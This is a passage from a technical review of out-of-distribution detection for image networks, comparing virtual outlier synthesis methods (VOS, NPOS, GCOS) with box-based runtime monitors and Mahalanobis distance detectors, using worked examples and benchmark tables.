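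VOS did not always have a clear lead. On BDD-100k with COCO as OOD data, CSI, which also trains the network to recognise rotated inputs, had an FPR95 of 47.1%. VOS's FPR95 was 2.8 points lower, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points over three runs.

FPR95 counts only the OOD objects that the object detector finds. With VOS, the network trained on BDD-100k drew 25% more boxes around OOD objects than the ordinary network and rejected 63% more of them. The extra boxes were a side effect, since Du and colleagues did not design the method to find more unknown objects.

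VOS also works for plain classifiers, which are trained without the location loss. On CIFAR-10, averaged over six OOD datasets, it had an FPR95 of 24.9% with a WideResNet and 22.5% with a DenseNet, about 8 and 5 points lower than the energy score. It beat the best competing method, which uses correlations between features, by only 2.5 and 0.7 points. Classification accuracy on the WideResNet fell slightly, from 94.8% to 94.7%.

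### What the fitted Gaussian adds

These comparisons show that training with virtual outliers helps, but not that the outliers need to come from a fitted Gaussian. Du and colleagues tested this by replacing them with outliers from other sources, using PASCAL-VOC as ID data and COCO as OOD data. The natural baseline is the energy score of a network trained without outliers.

| Source of outliers | AUROC (%) |
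|---|---|
| Real images from OpenImages (Outlier Exposure) | 90.2 |
| Fitted class Gaussians (VOS) | 88.7 |
| Plain Gaussian noise as feature vectors | 86.0 |
| None (energy score) | 83.7 |
| GAN images | 83.7 |
| Image regions that the network considers background | 77.3 |
| Real feature vectors plus Gaussian noise | 68.0 |
| Randomly chosen regions without a known object | 66.0 |
| Blends of two training objects (better of two versions) | 64.0 |

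Training against plain noise, which uses no class information, accounts for 2.3 of the 5.0 points that VOS gains over energy. Fitting the Gaussians adds the other 2.7. The evidence for this modest gain is limited because it comes from one pair of datasets, the standard deviation for VOS is 1.2 points, and the paper's table gives no spread for noise.

Further down the table, adding noise to real feature vectors made detection much worse than using no outliers at all. The noisy vectors can remain so close to real ones that the network must classify nearly identical features as both familiar and unknown. According to Du and colleagues, regions without a known object fail for a similar reason, because their features are distributed much like those of ID objects. Plain noise is so easy to tell apart from real features that it does little to tighten the boundary. The fitted Gaussian provides the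 location and scale needed to place outliers between these extremes.

The poor result for the GAN images may not be due to the images alone, because the appendix describes a different loss for them, one that pushes the class probabilities towards being equal. Real outliers performed best, by 1.5 points, so where a suitable collection of them exists, VOS can substitute for it but does not improve on it.

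How the network is trained on the outliers also affects detection. On PASCAL-VOC, FPR95 was 47.5% with the logistic loss and 65.3% when the outliers were treated as one more class. An earlier energy loss, which has two margins to tune, came close to the logistic loss on PASCAL-VOC, at 49.8%, but its FPR95 was 10 points higher on BDD-100k.

### Sensitivity to the settings

Du and colleagues chose the settings with a separate OOD set, made by adding speckle noise to PASCAL-VOC images, to avoid tuning on the test data. Performance in these experiments depended heavily on the settings. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 increased FPR95 to 99.3% and lowered mean average precision from 48.7% to 36.4%. Introducing the outliers after 2,000 iterations instead of 12,000 lowered AUROC from 83.4% to 78.6%.

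A short queue also lowers AUROC, which was 77.0% with 50 vectors per class and 83.4% with 1,000 per class. One likely reason is that 50 vectors from each of 20 classes make only 1,000 in total, fewer than the 1,024 features. The estimated covariance then has no spread in some directions, so the virtual outliers never deviate from the class mean in those directions.

Keeping the ten least likely draws per class instead of one lowered AUROC from 83.4% to 74.3%. The larger number of outliers is a more plausible cause than their position, because with 1,024 features the tenth least likely draw is almost as far out as the least likely. Du and colleagues, however, treat this setting as a choice of how improbable an outlier must be. FPR95 was 69.7% with four outliers per class, 57.6% with five and 76.3% with ten, which suggests that results vary a good deal between training runs.

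### When a class doesn't look like a Gaussian

The main objection to VOS is that a fitted Gaussian may not have low density in the space between and around real classes. Suppose a class has a single feature, with half of its training values near 0 and half near 10. The fitted Gaussian has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5. Its density is highest at 5, where the class has no members, and the least likely of 10,000 draws lies near −14 or 24. VOS therefore places no virtual outliers in the gap, so the network isn't trained to treat an unfamiliar object with a value of 5 as an outlier.

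*Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (Tao, Du and colleagues, 2023) replaces the Gaussian with distances between training vectors. The method, NPOS, scales every feature vector to length 1 and measures the distance from each to its k-th nearest neighbour, with k in the hundreds. A large distance means the vector lies in a sparse area. NPOS takes a few hundred of the most isolated vectors in each class, draws about 1,000 candidates around each by adding Gaussian noise, and keeps the candidate farthest from its own k-th nearest training vector. In the one-feature example, a member at the inner edge of either cluster could produce an outlier in the gap.

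NPOS uses a Gaussian only as local noise and makes no assumption about the shape of a class. A small network learns to separate the outliers from real features without first reducing them to an energy. NPOS also replaces the classification loss with one that pulls each feature vector towards a reference vector for its class. At run time, the detector computes confidence from the angles between the new feature vector and these reference vectors and, as with VOS, doesn't use the density estimate.

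The two methods thus differ in more than their outliers. To separate the effects, Tao and colleagues ran VOS with the NPOS losses, so that only the source of the outliers differed, and also ran NPOS with the ordinary classification loss. They fine-tuned CLIP, a network pretrained on captioned images, on 100 ImageNet classes. The average FPR95 over four OOD datasets was as follows.

| Source of outliers | Ordinary classification loss | Loss that pulls classes together |
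|---|---|---|
| Class Gaussians | 19.2% | 15.1% |
| Isolated training vectors | 17.9% | 5.8% |

NPOS has a large advantage in the right-hand column, which is the fairer comparison because only the outliers differ there. The advantage almost disappears in the left-hand column, so better outliers seem to help mainly when the classes are already compact. The energy score without outliers reached 19.3% on this task, so the original VOS gained almost nothing over it.

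The advantage also shrinks with more classes. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, NPOS had an FPR95 of 37.9%, compared with 41.3% for the version of VOS with the new losses, and both had an AUROC of 91.2%. NPOS did better on plants and textures but worse on both sets of scenes.

For networks trained from scratch, Tao and colleagues report larger differences between NPOS and the original VOS. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 was 10.2% for NPOS and 27.9% for VOS. On CIFAR-100, it was 40.8% for NPOS and 68.2% for VOS. The classification losses differ here too, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the outliers. With scene photographs as OOD inputs for CIFAR-100, however, NPOS accepted 80.4% of them and VOS 30.0%.

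NPOS is very sensitive to some of its settings, including the number of candidates around each isolated vector. On the 100-class task, FPR95 was 5.8% with 1,000 candidates, 10.6% with 1,400, and 19.3% with 600, which is no better than the energy score. *OVOR* (2024), which applies NPOS to networks that learn new classes in stages, notes that it can output vectors that lie among the training samples, even though it searches in sparse areas.

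*LS-VOS* (2023) applies the idea to 3D object detection from laser scans. It generates outliers with an auto-encoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. A setting controls how closely the outliers resemble ID features.

### Moving where the features hardly vary

Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, raise the related objection that real anomalies often have a structure that random draws from the tail of a Gaussian don't capture, and that virtual outliers may overlap with valid inputs or fall in irrelevant places. Their method, GCOS, keeps the mean and covariance but uses them differently.

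For each class, GCOS finds the principal components of the features, which are directions at right angles to each other, ordered by how much the training data vary along them. It sets aside the leading components that together account for 90% of the variance. The remaining directions are those in which training inputs hardly differ. GCOS starts at the class mean μ and moves along one of these directions, v, by an amount α:

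z = μ + α · v

To choose α, GCOS measures the Mahalanobis distances of a held-out set of ID inputs and finds their 95th and 99th percentiles. It then uses binary search to find the values of α at which z reaches these two distances, and draws α at random between them. This is meant to produce an outlier that is slightly too unusual to be normal but not so extreme that it is trivial to detect.

For example, suppose a class has two features with variances of 25 and 0.04, and squared distances of 6.0 and 9.2 at the two percentiles. Moving a distance α along the second feature changes the squared distance by α²/0.04, so α lies between about 0.49 and 0.61. The outlier is much closer to the mean than the many training vectors that lie 5 or more away along the first feature, and it is unusual only because the class hardly varies along the second.

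With many features, these outliers are easier to tell from normal inputs than one would expect from the percentiles. The networks in the main experiments have 128 features, and if those were Gaussian, the 95th percentile of the squared distance would be about 155. In a normal input, that total is spread over all 128 directions, but GCOS puts all of it into one, so the outlier is more than 12 standard deviations from the mean in that direction.

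The training loss penalises the network whenever the energy of a real input is not lower than that of an outlier by a margin that adapts to the spread of energies in the current batch. The run-time detector is the ordinary energy score.

Karzanov and Detyniecki focus on OOD inputs that closely resemble the training data: digits with swapped colours, unfamiliar dog breeds, defective products from MVTec, and retinal photographs showing diseases the network did not learn. The table gives AUROC in percent for their main results and for the average of five further training runs.

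| Dataset | No outliers | VOS | GCOS, main result | GCOS, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 85.6 | 94.7 | 99.5 | 92.9 |
| Dog breeds | 88.4 | 99.3 | 99.6 | 97.4 |
| Product defects | 94.9 | 80.4 | 95.6 | 98.7 |
| Retinal images | 69.7 | 70.5 | 79.2 | 76.6 |
| Average | 84.6 | 86.2 | 93.5 | 91.4 |

GCOS has a better average than VOS, but more than half of the gap in the main results comes from the product defects, where VOS did far worse than training without outliers. On digits and dogs, the five-run averages for GCOS are lower than the VOS results, but the VOS figures have no reported spread, so it's unclear which method is better. The five-run average of 91.4% for GCOS is slightly below the 92.0% that Karzanov and Detyniecki report for NCIS, which generates outliers with a diffusion model, a much slower kind of image generator.

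FPR95 is especially unstable in these tests. For the dog breeds, it was 0% in the main result but averaged 24% over the five runs. The test has only 100 ID images, so the threshold depends on about five of them.

On more standard benchmarks, GCOS and VOS performed similarly. With 100 ImageNet classes, average AUROC was 94.3% for GCOS and 94.1% for VOS. On CIFAR-10 both averaged 90.8%, but GCOS had a higher FPR95, 43.3% against 36.0%. On CIFAR-100, GCOS did worse than VOS on both measures. For object detection on PASCAL-VOC with COCO as OOD data, FPR95 was 51.3% for GCOS and 47.5% for VOS.

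Karzanov and Detyniecki also tried a different run-time check on their trained networks. For each class, the check ranks a new input's score among the scores of held-out ID inputs, and it rejects the input if the score is too unusual for every class. This gives a threshold with a statistical guarantee on false alarms, but detection was much worse. The best of three versions reached an AUROC of 98.9% on coloured digits, but none exceeded 50% on dog breeds. Karzanov and Detyniecki suspect that the held-out sets were too small, since the dog dataset has only 1,394 training images. That doesn't obviously explain the results on retinal images, where the network had 28,086 training images and two of the three versions still scored below 50%.

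## Recording permitted ranges and rejecting what falls outside

The Mahalanobis detector and VOS both rely on a fitted Gaussian, and VOS also requires retraining. A box monitor needs neither, because it only checks whether each feature stays within the range recorded in training. In the nine-vector example, the Gaussian for class B extends to negative values of the first feature, which the network can't produce, while the recorded range runs from 0 to 0.04.

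Much of the work on boxes comes from researchers in formal methods, who want monitors that suit safety-critical systems. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021) argue in *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions* that confidence-based monitors need calibration before use in such systems. The calibration error is hard to guarantee for autonomous driving because nobody knows the distribution of real-world driving data. A range check does not estimate probabilities. An engineer can see which feature broke which limit, and a formal proof about the network can start from the ranges. But a box treats every value between its two limits as equally acceptable, however rare it was in training.

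### From program analysis to neuron patterns

Henzinger and colleagues take the idea of storing intervals from a 1976 paper by Patrick Cousot and Radhia Cousot on program analysis. Program analysis aims to establish what a program can do in every possible run. An analyser keeps an interval for each variable instead of listing all its possible values. The interval must include every value the variable can take, but it may also include values that never occur. If the interval for an index into a ten-entry array is 0 to 9, the program never reads past the end of the array.

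This guarantee is weaker when the method is applied to neural networks. A program analyser's intervals hold for every run because it derives them from the code, but a box monitor derives its intervals from a sample of inputs, so they are only certain to hold for that sample.

An earlier monitor by Chih-Hong Cheng, Georg Nührenberg and Hirotoshi Yasuoka (2019) stored even less about each neuron, recording only whether it was on or off. The monitor replaces positive values with 1 and all others with 0, which turns a feature vector into a string of bits. It stores every string that occurs in training and rejects an input whose string is new. A more lenient version also accepts strings that differ from a stored one in at most κ positions.

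In the nine-vector example, class A produces only the string 11, while class B produces 11 and 01. A new vector at (0.20, 0.24) also produces 11, so the monitor accepts it even though neither class has a training vector nearby. With κ = 1, the monitor accepts all four possible strings. Real layers have far more possible strings, about a trillion for 40 neurons.

Storing so many strings is difficult. The 2019 monitor uses a binary decision diagram, a graph that represents a set of strings compactly. Looking up a string takes time proportional to the number of neurons, but building the diagram can take a lot of memory. Henzinger and colleagues built one for a layer of 40 neurons but ran out of memory, at 8 GB, for a layer of 84. Later researchers avoided the diagram by keeping the strings in an array and comparing them in parallel on a graphics processor. Another extension uses two bits per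 neuron to distinguish four ranges of values instead of two.

### Building and checking boxes

Henzinger and colleagues summarise the neuron values themselves by their minimum and maximum. They first run the training data through the trained network and collect the feature vectors of correctly classified inputs, separately for each class. Leaving out misclassified inputs reduced missed detections in their experiments.

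They then divide each class into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups vectors around k centres. To choose k, they start with one cluster and add more as long as each addition reduces the sum of squared distances to the centres by at least a fraction τ. Suppose that sum is 100 with one cluster, 60 with two, 50 with three and 48 with four. The successive reductions are 40%, 17% and 4%, so the class gets three clusters if τ = 0.07 and two if τ = 0.3.

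Each cluster C receives one box, which has the following interval for feature j:

[l_j, u_j] = [smallest z_j in C, largest z_j in C]

At run time, the network predicts a class, and the monitor checks only that class's boxes. It accepts the prediction if at least one of these boxes contains the feature vector, meaning that l_j ≤ z_j ≤ u_j for every feature j.

With one cluster per class, the nine vectors give these boxes:

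| Class | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 to 0.52 | 0.45 to 0.51 |
| B | 0 to 0.04 | 0.27 to 0.39 |

Henzinger and colleagues show two new inputs that the network assigns to class A. The first has the feature vector (0.50, 0.51), which lies in A's box, so the monitor accepts it. The second has (0.20, 0.24), and both values are below the box's ranges, so the monitor rejects it. The monitor would also reject an input that the network assigned to A but whose features lay in B's box.

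Clustering helps when a class has several separate groups. If a class has values near 0 and near 10, a single box accepts 5, but separate boxes around the two groups reject it. A single Gaussian fitted to the same class has its highest density in the gap between the groups.

A box for d features stores 2d numbers, or 80 for a layer of 40 neurons, however many training inputs it summarises. Checking a vector takes at most 2d comparisons per box. Adding a training input to an existing cluster only means moving any bound it falls outside. Clustering takes most of the time, at 158.8 seconds on MNIST, compared with 7.6 seconds for building the boxes and 2.1 seconds for monitoring all 10,000 test images.

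Rejecting predictions below a confidence threshold α is a special case of this scheme. The monitored features are the softmax probabilities, and each class has one box. The box for class i requires that class's probability to be between α and 1 and leaves the other probabilities unrestricted. With α = 0.9 and three classes, the box for the first class accepts any output whose first probability is at least 0.9. These boxes are set without training data. A learned box, by contrast, limits every feature on both sides, so it can also reject unusually high values.

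### Two propositions

The first of two propositions that Henzinger and colleagues state about their monitor is that it accepts the network's prediction for every input used to build it. This follows because each box contains all the vectors of its cluster. The guarantee does not cover training inputs that the network misclassified, because their vectors don't go into the boxes. A distance detector with the usual threshold has no such guarantee, because it rejects 5% of ID inputs by design.

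The second proposition concerns boxes that have "converged", meaning that no further input of a known class would enlarge them. A monitor with converged boxes accepts every correct prediction, so any prediction it rejects must be wrong.

This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the boxes have converged. A correct prediction causes a false alarm if its feature vector lies outside the boxes, which is exactly when adding the vector would enlarge them. So "converged" means nearly the same as "no false alarms remain". No finite set of inputs can confirm this for every input the network might receive.

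Boxes converge slowly. If a box records the range of n values of a single feature, and the values never repeat, the next value from the same distribution falls outside that range with probability 2/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 values is equally likely to be the smallest or the largest. For n = 1,000 this is about 0.2%, but with 283 such features, a valid input would violate 0.57 intervals on average. Clustering makes the problem worse because it leaves fewer values in each box. The problem is somewhat smaller for ReLU features, since many of them have a lower limit of exactly 0.

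Neither proposition limits missed detections. A monitor with infinitely wide intervals satisfies both, because it never rejects anything. The second proposition also doesn't imply that a rejected input is OOD, since the input could be a familiar object that the network has misclassified.

### The 2020 experiments

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on four image datasets. For each dataset, they trained networks on the first k classes, with k varying from two upwards. They then ran each network on test images of all classes, so the classes left out of training were unknown to it. Changing the order of the classes made no significant difference. They list the layers they monitored by counting back from the output.

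| Dataset | Classes | Layers watched | Neurons watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | last four | 283 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | last five | 602 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | last four | 826 |
| German traffic signs | 43 | last hidden layer | 84 |

Henzinger and colleagues counted every rejected wrong prediction as a success, whether the image belonged to an unknown class or to a known class that the network had confused with another. This affects the CIFAR-10 results most, where accuracy on the known classes fell as low as 71%. The detection rates therefore combine OOD detection with error detection and are not directly comparable with FPR95 or AUROC.

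To imitate convergence, they also built boxes from the training and test images of the known classes together. False alarms disappeared, as the first proposition guarantees, because they tested the monitor on the same test images they had used to build the boxes. Although the boxes now made room for these valid images, the monitor often detected almost as many wrong predictions as before.

Each class in the traffic-sign dataset had fewer than 1,000 training images, too few for the boxes to converge sufficiently. Henzinger and colleagues used fewer clusters for this dataset, with τ = 0.3 instead of 0.07, and enlarged the boxes by 10%.

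They also compared running times with the on/off monitor on MNIST. That monitor took 48 seconds to build and 17 seconds to run on a single layer, while boxes took 8 seconds to build and 2 seconds to run on four layers. The 8 seconds appear to leave out the clustering, which would add to the build time. Boxes were clearly faster to run, which matters more for a monitor in use.

#### Watching several layers

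A monitor that covers several layers keeps separate boxes for each and accepts a prediction only if it passes the check at every layer. Joining the layers' features into one long vector gives identical results when each class has one box. With several boxes per class, the results can differ because an input may match one cluster in one layer and a different cluster in another. Separate boxes accept such a mismatch, but they avoid the difficulty of clustering very long vectors.

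On MNIST, Henzinger and colleagues tried monitoring all combinations of the last three hidden layers. Adding layers produced more warnings, and most of the extra warnings were correct. The last layer alone was precise enough when the network had been trained on many digits, but when it had been trained on few, several layers together detected more than any single layer.

#### Balls and octagons

A ball or an octagon can also enclose a cluster. Henzinger and colleagues found balls too coarse to be effective, because a ball has the same radius in every direction while a network's features have very different ranges. An octagon adds limits on the sum and difference of every pair of features, which cuts off corners of the box. This makes it more precise but increases storage for d neurons from 2d numbers to about 2d², or from 80 to 3,200 for 40 neurons. A tighter shape can detect more unknown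 inputs, but it can also reject more valid ones.

In the MNIST comparison, boxes on four layers detected more and raised fewer false alarms than octagons on the second-to-last layer, and they took 2 seconds instead of 121. Watching more layers with a shape that is quick to compute was therefore a better use of computing time than watching one layer with a slower shape. The comparison doesn't show that a box encloses a given layer better than an octagon, because the number of layers differed as well as the shape.

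### How coarse are the boxes?

Henzinger and colleagues used a single clustering threshold τ for all classes and layers of a dataset. In *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021) examined how to choose τ. They measured how much of a class's single large box the smaller cluster boxes cover. To do this, they divided each side of the large box into as many equal parts as there are vectors and counted the cells that the cluster boxes touch.

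In one example, five vectors form two clusters. The three vectors in the first cluster span 0.1 to 0.2 in the first feature and 0.5 to 1.0 in the second, while the two in the other cluster span 0.6 to 1.0 and 0.2 to 0.3. A single box around all five vectors spans 0.1 to 1.0 in the first feature and 0.2 to 1.0 in the second, and is divided into a 5 × 5 grid. The first cluster's box touches four of the 25 cells and the second's touches three, so the coverage is 7/25, or 28%. The two boxes fill only 12.5% of the large box's area, but a cell counts as covered even if a box touches just part of it.

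Coverage changed little when τ was near 0 or near 1, so most of the useful choices lie in between. Wu and colleagues locate that middle range by binary search and then choose τ for each class and layer according to the monitor's performance. Separate values gave better F1 scores than a common value, where F1 combines missed detections and false alarms in one number. On the data used to choose the values, separate values should do at least as well as a common one, because they can all be set equal.

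They also build boxes from inputs that the network wrongly assigned to the class. The monitor then has three possible outputs:

- "accept" if the vector lies only in a box of correctly classified inputs;
- "uncertainty" if it lies both in such a box and in a box of misclassified inputs;
- "reject" if it lies in no box of correctly classified inputs.

The additional boxes can therefore turn an acceptance into "uncertainty" but cannot cause a rejection. Many uncertain outputs suggest either that the boxes are too coarse or that the network doesn't separate correct from incorrect decisions at that layer.

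A small network in their paper illustrates the first cause. The first feature ranges from 0.078 to 0.222 in one group of correctly classified inputs and from 0.69 to 0.79 in another. Two misclassified inputs fall between the groups, at 0.289 and 0.389. The second feature follows the same pattern. A single box around both groups would also contain the misclassified inputs, and the monitor would return "uncertainty" for them. With a separate box around each group, the overlap disappears and the monitor rejects the misclassified inputs.

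Wu and colleagues tested 480 monitors, one for each combination of ten digits, four layers and 12 values of τ. They used MNIST digits as known inputs and Fashion-MNIST images as unknown ones. The monitors on the last layer raised very few false alarms but missed many unknown inputs. Smaller values of τ reduced the misses considerably, and in most cases the monitors accepted fewer valid inputs only when τ was below about 0.1. Very small values can leave a single vector in a cluster, which shrinks the box to a useless point. One unfamiliar dataset is weak evidence for choosing a threshold. Cheng and colleagues used the same pair of datasets in their own demonstration and call the pairing a counterexample to principled data collection.

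### Boxes for object detectors

*BAM* adapts the method to Faster R-CNN, where every detected object has its own feature vector of 1,024 values. Building the monitor takes four steps.

1. Run the training images through the object detector and collect, for each class, the feature vectors of all sufficiently confident predictions of that class. The definition refers to the predicted class and does not require the prediction to be correct, unlike that of Henzinger and colleagues.
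2. Divide the vectors of each class with k-means. The number of clusters is the number of vectors divided by a target size ρ, rounded down, so 70,000 vectors and ρ = 100 give 700 clusters.
3. Build the tightest box around each cluster.
4. Enlarge the boxes until they accept 95% of ID objects, starting with the vectors that lie closest to a box.

The last step requires a distance between a vector and a box. BAM adds up how far each feature's value lies below its lower limit or above its upper one. In the nine-vector example, (0.20, 0.40) lies 0.10 and 0.05 below A's limits, so its distance from A's box is 0.15. The sum is not scaled by how much each feature usually varies, so a deviation of 0.1 counts the same in a feature with a range of 0.04 as in one with a range of 4. The Mahalanobis distance would scale the two differently.

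The target size ρ leads to far more boxes than the stopping rule with τ normally would. A monitor with thousands of boxes can take more storage than a Gaussian, even though a single box takes much less. For the class "car" in BDD-100k, one version of the monitor had 7,000 boxes. Each box stores 2,048 numbers, so this class alone requires about 14 million, whereas a covariance matrix for 1,024 features has about one million.

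The check remains fast because a graphics processor can compare many boxes at once. On the driving dataset KITTI, average processing time rose from 40.8 to 41.1 milliseconds. With 7,000 boxes and 1,000 proposed regions in one image, it rose from 85.4 to 94.4 milliseconds, about 11%.

A monitor can also record ranges for the detected objects instead of the network's features. Chen and colleagues divide the image into regions and record where objects of each class appeared in the training labels, how large they were and how they moved between frames. Their monitor reports an abnormality when, for example, the object detector finds a pedestrian in a region where the training data never had one. It works with any object detector because it doesn't use neuron activations, but for the same reason it can't detect that an object is unknown if its position and size are plausible.

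### Gaussian intervals inside clusters

A single extreme training value can greatly enlarge a box. In *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024) replace the extremes with an interval meant to contain about 95% of the values. Like Henzinger and colleagues, they cluster the feature vectors of each class with k-means. They then fit a separate one-dimensional Gaussian to each neuron in each cluster and use it to set that neuron's interval.

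If each of 40 independent neurons has a 95% chance of staying within its interval on a valid input, requiring all of them to do so would reject 87% of valid inputs. The monitor therefore counts the neurons within their intervals and raises an alarm if the count is below a threshold. Hashemi and colleagues set the threshold so that 90% of correctly classified in-distribution inputs pass.

Using intervals again requires an assumption about the distribution, though a weaker one than a full Gaussian for each class. An interval of two standard deviations on either side of the mean contains about 95% of the values if they are Gaussian. For an arbitrary distribution, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only 75%. Cheng and colleagues recommend this more cautious bound over assuming that neuron values are Gaussian. Here, however, the threshold comes from held-out data, so a wrong percentage affects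 how well the monitor separates valid inputs from out-of-distribution ones more than how many valid inputs it rejects.

Hashemi and colleagues tested whether the monitor catches wrong predictions, so they included misclassified ID images and left out OOD images that the network had classified correctly. The table gives the percentage of alarms for a network trained on CIFAR-10. The results for unclustered intervals and for three clusters come from the same layer.

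| Inputs with wrong predictions | Intervals, unclustered | Intervals, three clusters | Full Gaussian, unclustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified CIFAR-10 images | 5.2 | 21.7 | 24.2 |
| Traffic signs | 19.0 | 39.0 | 57.0 |
| Textures | 4.0 | 15.0 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 3.0 | 20.0 | 25.0 |

Clustering clearly improved the interval monitor, but even with clusters it missed most of the wrong predictions. Without clusters, it did worse on three of these four types than rejecting 10% of all inputs at random, which would catch about 10% of the wrong predictions.

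The full Gaussian, which accounts for correlations between neurons, did better than the clustered intervals on six of the 11 types of input. Clustering made the full Gaussian worse on every type. This may be because each cluster has fewer vectors for estimating a whole covariance matrix, while an interval for each neuron needs much less data.

On traffic-sign images, the clustered monitor caught 49.9% of the misclassified ID inputs, compared with 21.7% without clusters and 41.1% for an earlier version of the Gaussian-interval monitor. Hashemi and colleagues did not test the original box monitor, because earlier work had found Gaussian intervals at least as good. They also showed that the monitor needs only some of the neurons. Using only the quarter of neurons that most influenced the class scores, it still caught 19.6% of the misclassified CIFAR-10 images.

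### Counting violated intervals

A membership check gives only a yes or a no. It rejects a vector that slightly exceeds one interval in the same way as a vector that leaves hundreds of them. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, a paper of March 2026, replaces this with a graded score. The method, BBAS, counts how many intervals the new input violates in each box of the predicted class and takes the lowest count:

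score(z) = smallest number of features outside [l_j, u_j], over the boxes of the predicted class

A score of 0 means that some box contains the vector, so rejecting every score above 0 gives the same result as the original check. Raising the threshold allows a few violations without changing the boxes. The score also allows boxes to be compared with other detectors, including by AUROC. BBAS does well against distance methods on several benchmarks.

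Counting violations ignores their size. In the nine-vector example, (0.40, 0.58) and (0.40, 5) each violate one interval of A's box, so both score 1. A second version of BBAS adds up the distances instead, as BAM does, and gives them scores of 0.07 and 4.49. But counting prevents a feature with large values from dominating the score.

BBAS also builds its boxes from summaries of intermediate layers. In an image network, each feature in these layers is a map of values, and storing a range for every position would take many intervals and make the monitor sensitive to where an object appears. BBAS instead uses each map's smallest value, largest value and share of positions with a positive value, together with the features of the last layer before the output. It scales each group of features except the shares to length 1, which discards overall magnitude, as *Mahalanobis++* does.

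Clustering such long vectors works poorly, because distances become less informative when there are many features. So BBAS forms the clusters using only the shares of positive positions, but builds the boxes using all the features. It repeatedly merges clusters, comparing two clusters by their most distant members. This tends to avoid long, thin clusters that would need large boxes. The number of clusters is the square root of the number of training inputs in the class, so a class with 5,000 images gets 70 boxes.

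All these scores depend on the predicted class, which can be misleading when the network gives two classes similar probabilities. BBAS therefore has another variant that averages the scores for all classes, weighted by their softmax probabilities. If two classes have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and scores of 10 and 40, the average is 22. When the predicted class has nearly all the probability, the average is close to that class's score, so this variant adds little for inputs that the network misclassifies with high confidence.

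### Boxes as assumptions in a proof

Cheng and other colleagues also came up with boxes, independently of Henzinger's group and at about the same time, while trying to prove properties of neural networks. One such property is that a network never outputs a dangerous steering angle. Proving this for every possible image is usually too hard because images have so many pixels and networks have so many layers. It may also be the wrong goal, since most combinations of pixels are noise that no camera will ever record.

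Cheng and colleagues describe how a box allows a safety proof to start in the middle of the network. The box contains the feature vectors of all training inputs at some layer, with a small margin δ on each side. A verification program looks for a vector inside the box that the remaining layers turn into an unsafe output. If no such vector exists, every input whose features lie in the box has a safe output. At run time, the monitor checks whether an input's features lie in the box.

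Intervals suit verification because ReLU networks are piecewise linear. Within one piece, the limits of the box are linear inequalities, which verification programs handle well. The on/off states of the neurons determine the piece, so a box that spans many combinations of states gives the program more cases to check.

The toy network is small enough to do this by hand. Its score for class A minus its score for class B equals z₁ − 0.6 · z₂. In B's box, z₁ is at most 0.04 and z₂ is at least 0.27, so the difference is at most 0.04 − 0.162 = −0.122, and the network chooses B everywhere in the box. The same property narrowly fails for A's box. At z₁ = 0.30 and z₂ = 0.51, the difference is −0.006, so the network chooses B there, although none of A's training vectors lies at that point.

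The guarantee holds for any input whose features lie in the box, including an OOD input that the monitor fails to detect. But it covers only the specified property. In the example, the proof shows that features in B's box always lead to the answer B, but it can't show that the object belongs to class B.

The proof also limits how far one can enlarge the boxes to avoid false alarms. With a margin of 0.07 on every side of B's box, the largest difference in scores is −0.01 and the proof still works, but a margin of 0.08 raises that difference to 0.006 and the proof fails. Splitting a class's box into smaller ones can help by excluding empty space where a property fails, but the verification program must then check each box separately.

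## Which inputs each detector accepts

The three methods accept regions of very different shapes. The Mahalanobis detector accepts an ellipse around each class mean, or an ellipsoid when there are more than two features. A box monitor accepts rectangles whose sides run parallel to the feature axes. VOS accepts any vector with a suitable energy, wherever it lies. Unless a source is named, the calculations below are this report's own, derived from the methods' formulas.

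### Three points in two dimensions

In the nine-vector example, A's box covers 0.30 to 0.52 in the first feature and 0.45 to 0.51 in the second, B's box covers 0 to 0.04 and 0.27 to 0.39, and the distance threshold is 5.04. The two detectors disagree about each of these new vectors:

| New vector | Predicted class | Box monitor | Squared distance | Distance detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.52, 0.45) | A | accepts | 6.34 | rejects |
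| (0.40, 0.53) | A | rejects | 2.26 | accepts |
| (0.10, 0.318) | B | rejects | 2.71 | accepts |

The first vector is a corner of A's box, combining the highest first value in A with the lowest second value. Both values occurred in training, but in different vectors, and a box does not record which values occurred together.

The second vector is only 0.02 above A's upper limit, and the box monitor rejects it because none of A's four training vectors happened to exceed 0.51. The third is farther outside, exceeding B's limit for the first feature by 0.06, which is one and a half times the width of the box. The distance detector accepts it because the shared covariance is computed partly from A, whose spread is much larger than B's.

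The second acceptance also depends on the shared covariance, which overstates A's spread in the second feature because it includes B's. If each class had its own covariance, the squared distances of the second and third vectors would be 6.4 and 31. The largest squared distances among the training vectors would be 2.7 for A and 3.4 for B, so the distance detector would reject both new vectors, as the box monitor does. The two detectors would then disagree only about the corner. Separate covariances are rarely practical for large networks, because estimating one for 1,024 features takes more than 1,024 training vectors per class.

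The box monitor's decision also depends on the predicted class. The vector (0.30, 0.51) is another corner of A's box, but the network assigns it to B, so the monitor checks only B's box and rejects the vector. The distance detector does not use the prediction and accepts the vector, whose squared distance from A is 4.7.

The distance detector accepts a larger region overall than the box monitor in this example. Each of its ellipses has an area of about 0.028, compared with 0.013 for A's box and 0.005 for B's. B's ellipse contains all of B's box.

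### Corners in 1,024 dimensions

With many features, the box becomes far more permissive than the ellipsoid. Suppose a class has 1,000 training vectors, each with 1,024 independent features drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. A typical vector then lies at a distance of about 32 from the mean.

The largest of 1,000 values of one feature is about 3.24 on average, so the box extends from roughly −3.24 to 3.24 in each feature. A corner has an extreme value in all 1,024 features, which puts it about 32 × 3.24, or 104, from the mean. The Mahalanobis detector, set to accept 95% of valid vectors, rejects anything more than about 33 from the mean, including these corners.

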